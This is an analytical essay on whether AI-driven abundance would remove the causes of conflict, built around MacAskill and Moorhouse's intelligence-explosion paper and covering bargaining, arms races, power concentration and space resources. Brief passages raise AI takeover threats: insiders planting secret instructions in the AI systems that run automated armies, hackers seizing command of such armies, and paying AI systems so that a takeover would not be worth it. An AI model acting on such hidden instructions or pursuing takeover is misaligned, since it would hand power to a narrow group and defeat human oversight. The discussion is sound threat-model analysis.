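# Would AI abundance end conflict? MacAskill and Moorhouse's answer

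## The objection and what the paper says about abundance

An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI that can do research drives very rapid progress in AI, and so in technology as a whole. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) argues that one is more likely than not this century, that it may well begin within a decade, and that it would require humanity to make a series of hard decisions faster than existing institutions can. William MacAskill is a philosopher and a co-founder of the effective altruism movement. He and Fin Moorhouse wrote the paper for Forethought, a research organisation that studies how the world should handle the arrival of very advanced AI. Many of the decisions that worry them involve conflict, including arms races, coups and scrambles for resources in space. But the same technology would also make humanity enormously rich,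 so a reader might ask why people who could have almost anything would keep fighting.

### From automated research to grand challenges

MacAskill and Moorhouse start by comparing the growth of human and AI research effort. Human research effort grows by about 4% a year worldwide. They estimate that, on the trends of early 2025, the computing power needed to run AI at a given level of ability falls about tenfold each year, while the computing power available to run it grows about two and a half times. Together, these trends could support a 25-fold yearly increase in the number of AI workers at that level. This matters little for science while AI cannot do a researcher's job. But once the combined effort of AI systems matches that of human researchers, which they think likely within two decades, total research effort starts growing at something like the AI rate.

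Technology would not speed up in proportion to research effort, because ideas get harder to find and researchers working in parallel duplicate one another's work. With both effects included, MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that fitting a century of progress into a decade takes a 600-fold rise in research effort over that decade. They raise the requirement to 10,000-fold to allow for slow experiments and scarce equipment. Their conservative scenario, in which training runs cannot get any larger and improvements in AI software do not speed up further improvements, still gives a ten-millionfold rise. To illustrate the pace, they imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 compressed into a decade. In that version, the atomic bomb falls on Hiroshima three months after the Manhattan Project begins, and the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours.

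An industrial explosion could follow. Human labour has always limited how fast factories can multiply, and robots that replace almost all of it would remove that limit. Output might double every few years or even every few months. Energy supply leaves plenty of room to grow. Capturing the sunlight that falls on less than 2% of the oceans or deserts would raise the world's energy use a hundredfold, and solar farms in space could collect over a billion times as much as that.

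MacAskill and Moorhouse use the term "grand challenges" for the most important developments that would follow. Their list includes AI takeover, new weapons, concentration of power, the lock-in of values, the treatment of digital minds, the governance of space, damage to public reasoning and discoveries nobody has yet imagined. A footnote in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* defines a grand challenge as a development where people's decisions shift the expected value of all life that began on Earth by at least 0.1% of a fixed scale. The scale runs from immediate, painless human extinction up to a civilisation in which everyone is perfectly morally motivated and works together for the best outcome. The expected value uses the probabilities an idealised observer would assign at the time, and the correct values or, if none are correct, the values people would prefer on reflection.

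This is a much lower bar than existential risk, which the philosopher Toby Ord defines as a threat to humanity's long-term potential. The footnote gives the example of a technology that might enable a totalitarian regime to seize 1% of all resources permanently. The paper does not spell out the arithmetic. On a scale where extinction is 0 and the best civilisation is 1, the seizure would lower the future's value by 0.01, assuming that value rises in proportion to resources, that the future would otherwise go as well as possible, and that the regime's share produces nothing of value. A decision that changes the probability of the seizure by ten percentage points would then change the expected value by 0.001, which is just enough to qualify.

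So abundance would have to achieve a great deal before the challenges stopped mattering. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a great-power war would mean a loss of half the scale, and that good policy could cut its probability from 4% to 2%. That policy is worth 0.01, ten times the threshold. If abundance made the war ten times less likely whatever anyone did, the same policy would cut the probability from 0.4% to 0.2%. It would then be worth 0.001, which just meets the threshold, so the war would still count as a grand challenge.

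A 1% share of an economy is still 1% after the economy grows a thousandfold, and the top of the scale rises too, because a well-run civilisation could do more with the extra wealth. A defender of abundance could reply that value levels off once everyone is rich, so losing 1% of resources would lose almost no value. The definition allows this view because it does not specify the correct values. Some of the challenges would remain even if people stopped fighting altogether. A peaceful, wealthy society could still mistreat billions of digital minds or lose control of its AI systems by accident.

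### The objection and who holds it

In its strongest form the objection has four steps:

1. People, companies and states fight largely over things that are scarce, such as land, energy, minerals and money.
2. AI and the industry it builds will make those things so plentiful that everyone can live far better than almost anyone does today.
3. The richer people are, the less they gain by taking more from others, and the more they lose if a war goes badly.
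4. So the stakes of conflict shrink as AI advances, and the challenges that arise from conflict shrink with them.

Put this way, the argument relies on people's self-interest and does not require them to become any less selfish, which makes it harder to dismiss as utopian.

Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, has come close to making it. Perrigo (2025), in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AGI and AI in the Military*, asked him how the wealth from AI would reach people who own none of it. Hassabis answered that fusion, better batteries or superconductors would bring the cost of energy close to zero. Cheap energy would mean cheap fresh water and cheap rocket fuel, and rockets would open the asteroids to mining. He said that in a world of limited resources things ultimately become zero-sum, so that one side's gain is another's loss, and he said of this scarcity, "It's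 not the only source, but it's a major source of conflict". His answer covers the first two steps and points towards the fourth. But Hassabis also asked whether people would still want power, answered "Probably", and left the matter to politics.

Perrigo (2025), in *Demis Hassabis Is Preparing for AI’s Endgame*, paraphrases Hassabis's vision more boldly, as one in which conflicts over scarce resources dissipate and an era of peace and abundance begins. Perrigo then disputes this vision, writing that abundance "won't dispel the incentives for companies and states to amass resources" and compete with their rivals.

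People continued to talk about abundance in 2026, though mostly without inferring that it would bring peace. In February Fortune (2026) reported that Hassabis still expected "radical abundance" to follow a turbulent decade. In March, according to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman repeated a remark he had seen online that people have spent centuries learning to organise society around scarcity and must now quickly learn to manage "abundance". The remark presents abundance as a new problem for institutions and doesn't predict peace. None of these statements contains all four steps.

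Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, quoted by The Decoder, sees "no strong reason" to think that AI will structurally favour democracy and peace. He argues that conflict is adversarial and that AI can in principle help both sides. His point explains why better technology need not bring peace, though it concerns AI as a tool and doesn't directly address how wealth affects people's motives. Economists can also question the second step. MIT FutureTech's *What will be scarce?* argues that scarcity will remain, but in new forms, after machines can make most things very cheaply. For example, some coffee shops are rolling back automation and hiring more baristas, because hospitality is part of what customers value. If new kinds of scarcity replace the old ones, then by the first step of the objection, people will have new things to fight over.

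### Abundance as an opportunity

The paper does not state and rebut this objection. It comes closest under the heading "Abundance", near the end of its list of grand challenges, where MacAskill and Moorhouse treat abundance as an opportunity that people could seize or waste. They describe three benefits.

One is what they call radical shared abundance. They estimate that a century of technological progress would more than double average incomes. An industrial explosion could then raise incomes dramatically further, with thousands of AI and robot assistants for each person who wanted them. They write that this "could strongly encourage cooperation", because leaders would care more about the size of the total than about getting a slightly larger share of it. But the claim is about leaders who "knew what was coming". A government that expects AI to add only a few points of growth has no reason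 to give up an advantage for the sake of abundance it doesn't believe is coming.

MacAskill and Moorhouse also expect rising incomes to make societies more careful and less warlike. They think advanced AI could make many more deals possible by finding trading partners, checking that each side complies, and letting parties make binding promises that would not be credible today. Their example is biological weapons. All major countries would probably prefer a world without them, but a ban is very hard to verify and enforce.

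MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that shared abundance, the first of these hopes, "isn't guaranteed", because the gains could go to a small group. Countries could also pass regulations that limit abundance, especially where entrenched interests oppose AI-driven growth or where most of the people who would benefit do not exist yet.

The figures in MacAskill and Moorhouse's paper imply that most of the danger could arrive before most of the wealth. They say that faster technological progress is enough to produce most of the grand challenges, even without an industrial explosion. A century of such progress would bring new weapons and tools for seizing power, but by itself it would multiply incomes by less than three. They estimate that technology contributed about 1% a year over the last century, which compounds to a factor of 2.7. The far larger gains depend on robots and factories, and they expect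 that build-up to start fairly gradually. The world would then have many of the means of catastrophe before it was rich enough for the objection to apply. This is an inference from their numbers, which they never apply to the claim that abundance ends conflict. It is a good reply to that claim for the transition, but it doesn't address the period afterwards.

### Leaving the problems to superintelligence

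MacAskill and Moorhouse do answer at length the objection that everything except alignment can wait. Alignment means making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend, and superintelligence is AI far more capable than any human. On this view, a badly misaligned superintelligence will take over and the other challenges will no longer matter, while an aligned one can be used to solve them, so early work on anything else is wasted. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this for some problems. Searching for new drugs by hand makes little sense if AI will soon do it far better. But some challenges come before the AI that could help with them. A small group could take over a country using AI of intermediate ability, and that group would then control the later superintelligence. Some opportunities also close early. Governments are already setting norms on autonomous weapons, treaties take years to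 negotiate, and rivals will find it easiest to agree on sharing power before they know who will win. Early work can also bring superintelligent help sooner, give more people access to it, and influence whether it flatters its users or makes them reconsider their views.

Both objections suggest that people can worry less about the grand challenges now, but for different reasons. People who want to wait expect future problems to be as serious as the paper describes and trust a better problem-solver to deal with them, while people who rely on abundance expect the quarrels to become pointless, whoever is around to settle them. An aligned superintelligence that obeys a dictator would be a better problem-solver, but it would not remove the reasons for quarrelling.

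The paper's reply to the case for waiting is therefore incomplete, and at one point MacAskill and Moorhouse assume what the abundance objection denies. They write that once superintelligence exists, the winner of the race to build it will no longer have an incentive to share power. A believer in abundance would ask why not, since the winner would already be richer than anyone in history and would not notice what it gave up by sharing. MacAskill and Moorhouse do not address that question there, so an answer has to draw on what they write elsewhere about power, space and values.

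The word "abundance" tends to blur three separate claims. The first is that abundance will be shared. This is a prediction about politics and ownership, and MacAskill and Moorhouse decline to make it. Even sympathetic writers expect delays. Altman and Pachocki (2026), in *Built for broad benefit*, compare AI to the electrification of rural America, whose benefits reached many people unevenly at first. The second claim is that abundance makes cooperation rational. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this claim about incentives, on the condition that leaders see what is coming. It could hold even if conflict continued, since people and governments do not always act on their interests or trust each other to keep a bargain. The third and much stronger claim is that abundance leaves nothing worth fighting over. Only this one would make the conflict-driven challenges moot. A single good that stays scarce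 however rich the world becomes would refute it, if people with the power to start a conflict want that good badly enough.

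## When a larger total makes sharing rational

MacAskill and Moorhouse think abundance favours cooperation because fighting shrinks the total and because a guaranteed share is better than a gamble. These reasons require different assumptions about what people want, but the authors don't separate them.

### A bigger total and a safer share

In a footnote to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse say that the United States and China might by default compete, and perhaps sabotage each other, to claim more of the world's resources or even power over the whole world. But if cooperation would help the world reach abundance safely, a country could accept a smaller share and still get more than it could expect from competing. This argument applies even to a government with linear preferences, which always values twice the resources twice as much. Such a government would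 rather have 30% of 1,000 units of resources than 60% of 400. The argument works only if cooperation produces the larger total, and MacAskill and Moorhouse limit their claim to those cases.

They also write that a guarantee of 20% of power and resources is worth more than a 20% chance of controlling everything. Elsewhere they prefer 80% of a very large pie to an 80% chance of all of it and a 20% chance of nothing. The expected amount is the same on both sides of each comparison, so diminishing returns can explain the preference but a larger total cannot. If the first fifth of the world's wealth does far more for a country than the last fifth, the country should accept a smaller expected share to avoid the risk of ending up with nothing. MacAskill and Moorhouse refer back to their passage on abundance when they make this insurance argument for the 80% share, but that passage contains the argument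 about a larger total.

The numbers in this example are illustrative and do not come from the paper. Suppose a country's income today is 1. Superintelligence will raise the total to 1,000, the winner of the race will take all of it, and a loser will keep 1. A country with a 20% chance of winning can either race or accept a guaranteed 200.

Its choice depends on its relative risk aversion, a number that measures how quickly extra income loses value. MacAskill and Moorhouse mention a figure of 1.4, which US federal guidelines assume for cost-benefit analysis. At that figure, an extra dollar is worth only 38% as much to someone whose income has doubled. The value of an income c is then u(c) = −2.5c^(−0.4). All the values are negative, but only the comparisons between them matter:

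- An income of 1 has a value of −2.50.
- An income of 200 has a value of −0.30.
- An income of 1,000 has a value of −0.16.

The gamble has an expected utility of 0.2 × (−0.16) + 0.8 × (−2.50), or −2.03, the same utility as a guaranteed income of about 1.7. The country should therefore take the 200, and would even accept less than a hundredth of that amount rather than gamble.

With linear preferences, the gamble is worth 200.8, slightly more than the deal. When the values are this close, the larger total from sharing could make the deal the better choice. If racing carried even a 0.5% chance of a catastrophe that left everyone with nothing, the gamble would be worth 199.8, less than the deal.

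A government that cares only about its share of the total would choose between a certain 20% and a 20% chance of everything in the same way whether the total were 1,000 or a million. It might still prefer the certain 20%, if going from nothing to a fifth mattered more to it than going from four fifths to the whole. But abundance would not make the certain 20% any more attractive, and could not compensate this government for a smaller share.

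The insurance argument depends on the gap between winning and losing. The country in the example would insist on 1.4, or 14%, of a total of 10, but would accept 0.17% of a total of 1,000. If the winner let losers keep 50 of that 1,000, the country would insist on about 73, or 7.3%. So people who expect the winner to share anyway have a weaker reason to want a treaty, although they also have less to fear from losing.

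The figure of 1.4 may also be wrong for the people who would make the decision. It comes from guidelines for weighing the costs and benefits of public policy. A leader who wants as much influence over the future as possible could have preferences much closer to linear.

### Agreeing before anyone has won

MacAskill and Moorhouse think that rivals should make such deals early, behind a "veil of ignorance". The phrase comes from the philosopher John Rawls, who imagined people choosing principles of justice without knowing what place they would have in society. The United States and China really don't know which of them will reach superintelligence first, and while that is so, both could gain from a binding promise that the winner will respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. The same reasoning applies within a country. Today almost all Americans might agree that no tiny group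 should be able to seize complete control of the government. But as it becomes clearer who could gain such power from AI, those people will do more to keep and extend it.

The worked example shows roughly how quickly the opportunity would close. The table lists the smallest guaranteed amount, out of 1,000, that a country should accept instead of racing.

| Chance of winning | Smallest acceptable amount with risk aversion of 1.4 | Smallest acceptable amount with linear preferences |
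|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.7 | 200.8 |
| 50% | 4.9 | 500.5 |
| 80% | 32 | 800.2 |
| 95% | 250 | 950.1 |
| 99% | 707 | 990.0 |
| 100% | 1,000 | 1,000 |

With diminishing returns, even a strong favourite should accept a modest share, and the smallest share it would accept rises sharply only when it is nearly sure of winning. Rivals can therefore reach a deal even if both are overconfident. If each put its own chances at 80%, they would together ask for only 64 of the 1,000. With linear preferences they would ask for 1,600, and no division could satisfy both.

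MacAskill and Moorhouse say that once a country has won, it no longer has an incentive to share, because it prefers 1,000 to 200. A believer in abundance can reply that diminishing returns apply to the winner too. In the example, a winner who gives away a fifth of the total loses about 0.015 on the scale of value, while a loser whose income rises from 1 to 200 gains 2.2. The winner would find the gift worthwhile even if it cared only 1/150 as much about the loser as about itself.

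I think the reply is a strong objection to the claim that winners will inevitably keep everything, but it depends on the winner having some goodwill. A purely selfish winner has a small reason to keep the fifth and no reason to give it up, and might also fear what a rival could do with 200.

### Making the promise hold

The early deal therefore faces a commitment problem. It would benefit both countries, but it can fail because neither trusts the other to keep it. Each knows that the winner will be better off breaking its word and that the loser may be too weak to stop it. A promise of 200 that the winner will probably ignore is worth little more than the 1 the loser gets anyway. Both countries may then race, even though both would have preferred an enforceable treaty.

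MacAskill and Moorhouse call it "very challenging" to make such commitments credible, but hope that AI will help. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* they suggest that two countries could build the terms of a treaty into their automated militaries, in a way that each could verify, or that "treaty bots" belonging to neither side could enforce the terms. Surveillance could be designed to show whether a country was complying without exposing its other secrets. AI negotiators could exchange confidential information, report only the agreed deal and forget everything else. Countries could also publish detailed specifications of how their AI systems will behave. If outsiders could check that a system followed its specification, they could better judge how threatening it was.

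Under these proposals, rivals need to bind themselves before they know who will win, but the AI that could enforce their commitments may arrive only when the race is nearly over. An enforcement system would also have to withstand a winner with superintelligence. Simpler measures could help in the meantime. MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend spreading data centres and the essential parts of the chip supply chain across democratic countries, to prevent any one group from gaining too much power. This could also give each partner something to withhold if another broke its promises, though it would do less for a bargain between the United States and China.

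Commitment technology also has dangers. MacAskill and Moorhouse discuss it mainly as a way for people to lock in their values, and two countries could create an agreement that lasted indefinitely even after both came to regret it. The technology would also make threats to destroy more believable, as well as promises to share. A country could bind itself irrevocably to retaliate against an attack with weapons of mass destruction, even if retaliation would hurt it too. This might deter an attacker, but a mistake could be disastrous.

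### Whether richer countries fight less

MacAskill and Moorhouse expect wealth to make countries less warlike, even without a treaty, and cite the political scientist Erik Gartzke in support. In *The Capitalist Peace* (2007), Gartzke compared pairs of countries year by year during the second half of the twentieth century. He found that economic development, free markets and similar foreign-policy interests were all associated with fewer wars and fewer militarised disputes, which include threats and shows of force. He argued that these factors also explained the peace that other researchers had credited to democracy.

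In Gartzke's account, development does more to change what countries fight about than to stop them fighting. Rich countries have little to gain from conquering land, because their wealth depends on skills and finance, which are easier to attract than to seize. But wealth lets them send forces farther from home, and they may use those forces when they object to another government's policies.

Dafoe (2011), in *Statistical Critiques of the Democratic Peace*, argued that Gartzke's result about democracy depended on leaving out observations from before 1966 and some involving communist countries, and on faulty controls for region and time. This criticism doesn't undermine the link between income and peace. But if democracy contributes to peace separately from wealth, AI that enriched autocracies would bring less peace than we would predict from income alone.

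As countries grow richer, their risk of conflict may rise before it falls. In *Violent Adolescence*, Boehmer and Sobek (2005) examined all states from 1870 to 1992 and found that those at a middle level of development were the most likely to start and join militarised conflicts. They argue that the poorest states have much to gain from territory but lack the means to take it, while rich economies rely on services and have less use for it. States in between still have reason to want territory and are able to fight for it.

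Economic progress can also make war more affordable. The economic historians Mark Harrison and Nikolaus Wolf found that wars became more frequent over more than a century, partly because the number of borders grew. In a University of Warwick summary of their work, *Wars steadily increase for over a century* (2011), Harrison says that productivity growth, democracy and trade should make politicians less willing to fight but have also made fighting cheaper: "We have more wars, not because we want them, but because we can." Together, these studies support the claim that wealth makes conquering territory less attractive to countries that are already rich, but they give much weaker support to a general rule that more income means less war.

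### Safety as a luxury

MacAskill and Moorhouse cite the economist Charles Jones for the claim that richer societies invest more in safety. Jones's *Life and Growth* (2013) begins with a "Russian roulette" model, in which each new round of research will probably raise consumption but has a small chance of killing everyone who takes part. As people get richer, further consumption adds less to their lives, and they have a more enjoyable life to lose. If relative risk aversion is 1 or more, the value of staying alive rises faster than consumption, and eventually even a tiny risk is not worth taking.

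Jones's formula gives rough numbers for this. If relative risk aversion is 2 and a year of life is worth 3.5 times a year's consumption, a ratio Jones uses for the United States, people should accept a risk of death of up to about 0.57% in exchange for 2% more consumption. If they were ten times richer, they should accept no more than about 0.05%.

Jones then adds life-saving research to the model. Each life becomes more valuable, but there are fewer deaths left to prevent. Safety therefore takes a growing share of resources only if risk aversion exceeds a threshold above 1, which depends on how effectively spending reduces deaths. Jones estimates this threshold at about 1.3. The guideline figure of 1.4 is only just above it, and at 1.2 resources would move away from safety in the model.

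The data mostly fit the hopeful case. Health made up about 7% of American research and development spending in 1960 and about 25% in 2007. But health spending includes cosmetic surgery and leaves out safer roads, and Jones reports mixed evidence on how the value people place on their lives changes with income. Some studies find that it rises about twice as fast as income, while a review of many studies finds that it rises more slowly than income. Another study found that when oil prices raised local incomes in the American South, hospital spending rose by a smaller percentage than incomes did. Jones replies that people may not change their habits much in response to a local and temporary gain.

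Jones's model has a single planner choosing for everyone, which is a more serious limitation for the grand challenges. It leaves out the risks that people may impose on others, which Jones notes could matter particularly for existential risks. An AI company would suffer only a small part of the harm from a global catastrophe, and a cautious company could lose the race to a reckless one. A rich public might therefore want much more safety than competing companies and governments choose to provide.

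### Ordinary growth and sudden growth

Most of this evidence concerns countries that became rich over decades. An industrial explosion could make them rich in a few years, and that speed may be dangerous. Boehmer (2010), in *Economic Growth and Violent International Conflict*, studied states around the world from 1875 to 1999 and found that several years of economic growth raised the risk of violent conflict between states. Boehmer theorizes that growth makes leaders more willing to answer a challenge and to escalate. Growth in military spending did not have the same effect, and economic slowdowns did not lead to violent conflict. A high income may therefore reduce the risk of conflict while a rapidly rising income increases it, and during an intelligence explosion countries would have both.

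Fast growth could also upset the balance of power before anyone could adjust. A country that grows one percentage point faster than its rival needs about 70 years to double its relative size. If one economy doubled every year and the other every two years, the same shift would take two years. The prospect of greater wealth would not reassure a government that expected to end up at its rival's mercy. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that a leading power might go to war while still ahead, or strike before a rival completed its missile defences.

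The reasons wealth has favoured peace might also weaken. An invader cannot easily capture the skills of a modern workforce, but it could capture robots, power stations and data centres that needed few local workers. If these produced most of the world's income, conquest could become profitable again. Sudden growth could also move many poor countries into the middling range that Boehmer and Sobek found most violent, although fast enough growth might move them through it quickly.

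Wealth could still make countries more peaceful once they have been rich for some time. But MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the technology explosion to raise the yearly risk of global catastrophe significantly for many years. They say society would behave more cautiously if it could gain more of the wealth from advanced AI before the catastrophic risks arrived.

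## Power, rank and space resources

However rich the world becomes, only one group can control a country's army, and only one person can be the richest. Space holds enormous amounts of energy and material, but a country that took most of them could permanently stay stronger than all the others. MacAskill and Moorhouse write a good deal about power and space but much less about rank.

### Rulers who need nobody

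Even dictators depend on soldiers, police and officials to stay in power, and these people can desert or overthrow them. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that AI could end this dependence. A ruler with AI officials and an army of perfectly obedient robots could suppress an uprising without anyone else's cooperation.

Such an army could also make coups easier. Insiders might plant secret instructions in the AI systems that run it. Hackers might take command of it, rather than just disable its weapons as they can with an ordinary army. A company with the most advanced technology might even build a new force, and the industrial explosion could let it do so very quickly.

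Economic power could become concentrated too. If AI and robots replace most workers, most income will go to the owners of capital and land, which are already distributed much more unequally than income. People who started with little could no longer catch up by working hard.

The economists Alex Imas, of Google DeepMind and the University of Chicago, and Phil Trammell, of the research group Epoch, discussed this problem with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in June 2026. Trammell expects that even small savings would buy a lot, because the prices of machine-made goods would fall quickly. Imas worries more about politics. People can now earn an income by working, but if they relied on a government payment for their basic needs, they would be at the mercy of whoever was in office. He sees an advantage in giving everyone company shares, since people would then have property rights. But a ruler who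 no longer needed anyone's support could take the shares away too.

Trammell and Imas could both be right, because people can become more comfortable while losing influence. Someone whose share of the world's wealth falls from a billionth to a trillionth is still ten times richer if total wealth grows ten-thousandfold, but has much less say in what happens.

MacAskill has made an argument much like the abundance objection. In an interview with Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, he said that most people don't try to take over because they are fairly happy with their lives and would not gain much. He would therefore train AI systems to dislike risk at least as much as humans do, and pay them for their work, so that attempting a takeover would not be worth it. He noted that others disagree, because paying AI systems would also give them resources to use in a takeover. The argument is less reassuring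 about human rulers, because an ambitious minority now needs help from many people who would rather have a quiet life, but might not need that help if it had automated forces.

### A head start that grows

MacAskill and Moorhouse describe several ways for a country or company to turn a temporary lead into lasting dominance. It could secure rare minerals or the best sites for power stations before others realised their value. It could build solar farms on the high seas, file patents on an unprecedented scale, or influence regulations in its favour.

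The lead could also grow. If two economies follow the same path of steady exponential growth, one a year behind the other, the ratio of their sizes stays constant. But an intelligence explosion could make the growth rate rise. MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate this with a toy model in which the size of an economy at time t is E(t) = e^(t^n), with n greater than 1. A leader with a head start of c has an economy of size e^((t+c)^n), so the ratio between leader and follower is e^((t+c)^n − t^n). With n = 2 and c = 1, this is e^(2t+1), which rises without limit.

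| Time | Follower's economy | Leader's economy | Leader ÷ follower | Follower's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 27% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 55 | 20 | 4.7% |
| 2 | 55 | 8,100 | 150 | 0.7% |

The follower becomes 55 times richer, but its share of the total falls from more than a quarter to less than 1%. Its citizens could live extremely well while their government lost almost all ability to resist the leader. If the follower were the rest of the world combined, the leader could become a world government in practice. MacAskill told 80,000 Hours that he finds it quite plausible that a single country will end up with most of the world economy.

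The result depends heavily on the size of the head start. A head start of 1 makes the leader 2.7 times larger from the beginning. With a head start of 0.1, the leader would be only 1% larger at first and 50% larger at time 2. By the time the follower's economy had grown a billionfold, the leader's would be only about two and a half times the size of the follower's.

The model also assumes that the follower cannot speed up by copying the leader. Imas suggested to Patel that if freely available models stay six or nine months behind the best ones, everyone will have very advanced AI soon after the leaders do. He compared AI to electricity, whose benefits went largely to its users rather than to the power companies. The gains would then spread widely if growth stayed moderate, but if growth kept accelerating, even six months could be a large head start.

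### More wealth, more weapons

A government that sees its share shrinking may decide to act while it still can. Political scientists use the term Thucydides' Trap for the danger that a leading power will go to war while it is still ahead. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that the weaker side can have a similar motive. If the United States were about to gain an overwhelming military advantage, China might use force to prevent it.

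Defensive technology can also lead rivals to attack. They might strike before a country completed its missile defences, because effective defences would let it attack first without fearing nuclear retaliation. This is an example of the security dilemma, in which one country's efforts to protect itself make others less safe. Wealth doesn't remove the dilemma, because a country's safety depends on how its forces compare with those of its rivals. If both sides double their forces, neither is safer, and a war between them could do more damage.

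An industrial explosion would let countries build much larger military forces. The destructive power of the world's explosives grew ten-thousandfold between 1925 and its peak in the 1980s. MacAskill and Moorhouse think that a full nuclear exchange with today's arsenals would probably not cause a catastrophic nuclear winter, but that an exchange with arsenals many times larger would be much more likely to. They also calculate that one large aircraft hangar could hold an insect-sized lethal drone for every person on Earth. Countries would not necessarily build such weapons. Nuclear arsenals have lost destructive power since the 1980s even though the world economy has grown. But governments that feared one another would have far more to spend on arms.

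Growth might also favour the governments least inclined to cooperate. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives the example of authoritarian countries that grow faster by reinvesting more of their output or by ignoring environmental rules. More cautious countries might then lower their own standards to keep up.

Abundance could create a new shortage on Earth, because waste heat would limit how much energy countries could use. If fusion power stations produced half as much energy as the planet receives from the Sun, their waste heat alone would warm it by tens of degrees. Countries would have to agree on how much energy each could use, which could cause disputes, or move their industry into space.

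### Competing for rank

Economists call a good positional if its value to its owner depends on having more or better than other people. MacAskill and Moorhouse do not argue from positional goods by name, but they discuss relative wealth, mainly because it can bring power. They say little about the satisfaction of being ahead.

The argument begins by distinguishing two kinds of selfish want. Abundance can satisfy someone who wants a comfortable home and good medical care, and that person may gain very little from a second fortune. But someone who wants the largest house in the city gains nothing when everyone's house doubles in size. Some wants unrelated to rank could also be hard to satisfy. If money could buy a much longer life or greater intelligence, even people who never compared themselves with others might want far more than today's billionaires can spend.

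Human attention would also stay scarce. Imas described to Patel an experiment that measured how much people would really pay for an art print. They would pay much more for a unique print if a person had made it than if AI had. When the researchers said there were 500 copies, the price of the human print fell sharply, while that of the AI print did not change. Imas thinks buyers of the unique print value a connection with the artist. Exclusivity alone would not explain the result, since a unique AI print is just as exclusive.

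If Imas is right, rich people may spend more of their money on other people's work and company. A scarcity of those seems unlikely to start wars. Trammell doubts that people will run out of machine-made things to want. He imagines someone in medieval Mongolia predicting that automation would give everyone enough yurts, yogurt and transport, so people would spend the rest of their money on singers. Instead, people invented many new things to buy, and singers still receive a negligible share of spending.

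Imas and Trammell disagree more about people who want wealth without limit. Imas argues that most people eventually feel they have enough, and that the rich have usually sought wealth partly to be admired. Many industrialists, for example, went on to build libraries. Trammell replies that a few exceptions could matter a lot, because people who never feel they have enough will save more and so end up with most of the wealth. In the past, their heirs squandered it or their foundations spent it, but that might stop if the owners could live indefinitely.

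To see how strong the effect could be, suppose two people start with equal fortunes that earn 10% a year. One reinvests everything, while the other spends enough that their fortune grows by only 5% a year. After a century the saver owns 99% of their combined wealth, even though the spender's fortune has grown about 130-fold. The economy would then mostly serve the wishes of the person hardest to satisfy. Trammell adds that people may want wealth for political, philosophical or religious influence, and that this can become an "arms race" over what society believes.

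People can also compete for rank without hurting anyone, as they do in chess, where only one person can be world champion. A rich society could support thousands of separate competitions in sport, art and scholarship, and people who did badly in one could try another. This is a good reply for most kinds of status, but a weaker one when high rank gives its holder power over everyone else, because the losers cannot escape that power by joining a different contest. A country that falls to second place in military strength cannot make itself safe by excelling in music. Rank alone is therefore a fairly weak reason to expect catastrophic conflict, but it becomes much more dangerous when it comes with power.

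### A permanent lead in space

A technological lead is normally temporary. MacAskill told 80,000 Hours that the leader's progress would eventually slow and the follower would catch up. But by then the leader might have claimed most of the resources in the solar system. A country that surrounded the Sun with solar farms could collect about two billion times as much energy as Earth receives in sunlight. A rival that later matched that country's technology might still be far weaker.

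*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* compares the takeover of space to the growth of Russia, which expanded its territory 50-fold between the mid-1500s and 1900, partly thanks to better weapons. Russia is still powerful today largely because of that land. The comparison understates how peaceful the takeover of space could be, because Russia conquered land where people already lived and nobody lives on the asteroids. The leader could dominate everyone else without attacking them or making them poorer, and a rival that tried to stop it would be the one using force.

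The rival would also have to launch everything out of Earth's gravity, which would give industry already in space something like the advantage of high ground.

Wiblin mentioned the writer Zach Weinersmith, who has described how hard it would be to run industries in space. MacAskill agreed that much of the current excitement is overblown. But he has in mind self-replicating robotic factories, with no humans to keep alive, and technology that AI might deliver in 10 or 15 years, though we would normally expect it after 2100.

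Wiblin's main objection was that agreements about space would not matter, because the leader would be overwhelmingly tempted to break them. MacAskill replied that a clear agreement would matter even if nobody could force the leader to keep it. Voters in a democracy might object to breaking a promise. Other countries could also threaten more credibly to intervene if everyone had already agreed that taking space resources was theft. The law is currently vague, because the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 does not explicitly rule out private ownership.

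MacAskill pointed out that the United States could have tried to dominate the world after the Second World War, when only it had nuclear weapons, but chose not to. Wiblin answered that this would have required far more violence than claiming resources in space. MacAskill conceded that the difference makes the problem harder. It also seriously weakens the comparison, because leaders who would refuse to bomb cities might not object to building solar farms.

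Wiblin also asked why the United States and China would share anything with a country like Indonesia, which has no chance of winning the race. MacAskill accepted that they might not. He still thinks dividing power between two countries would be better than control by one country or company, and would reduce the risk of war. He would like countries to set up institutions while they are still uncertain who will lead, so that a later leader would find those institutions hard to ignore, but he doesn't claim to know how to design them. The paper suggests some first steps, such as requiring United Nations approval for claims in space. Countries could agree that such rules would take effect only once the space economy reaches 1% of the size of Earth's.

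A leader with so much energy could easily be generous, but people on Earth would depend on the leader's goodwill indefinitely. A government might fight to avoid that even if it expected to be treated well.

### Who gets the stars

The race might extend beyond the solar system. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that accelerating ten billion one-kilogram probes to 99% of the speed of light would take less than a minute of the Sun's output. That is about one probe for every galaxy we could reach, and each galaxy has around 100 billion stars. A probe could carry the information and machinery to start a new civilisation. Nobody who left much later could overtake it, so MacAskill thinks the division of the stars might be settled when the probes depart.

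This division would last only if the first settlers could keep what they had claimed. MacAskill and Moorhouse think that star systems may be defence-dominant, meaning easier to hold than to capture. Attackers would have to cross enormous distances, and would gain little because trade and communication would be so slow. Defenders could also surround their systems with dust. Hitting one gram of it at 99% of the speed of light would release as much energy as about 130,000 tonnes of TNT. Attackers could travel more slowly to survive the dust, but that would give the defenders more time to prepare.

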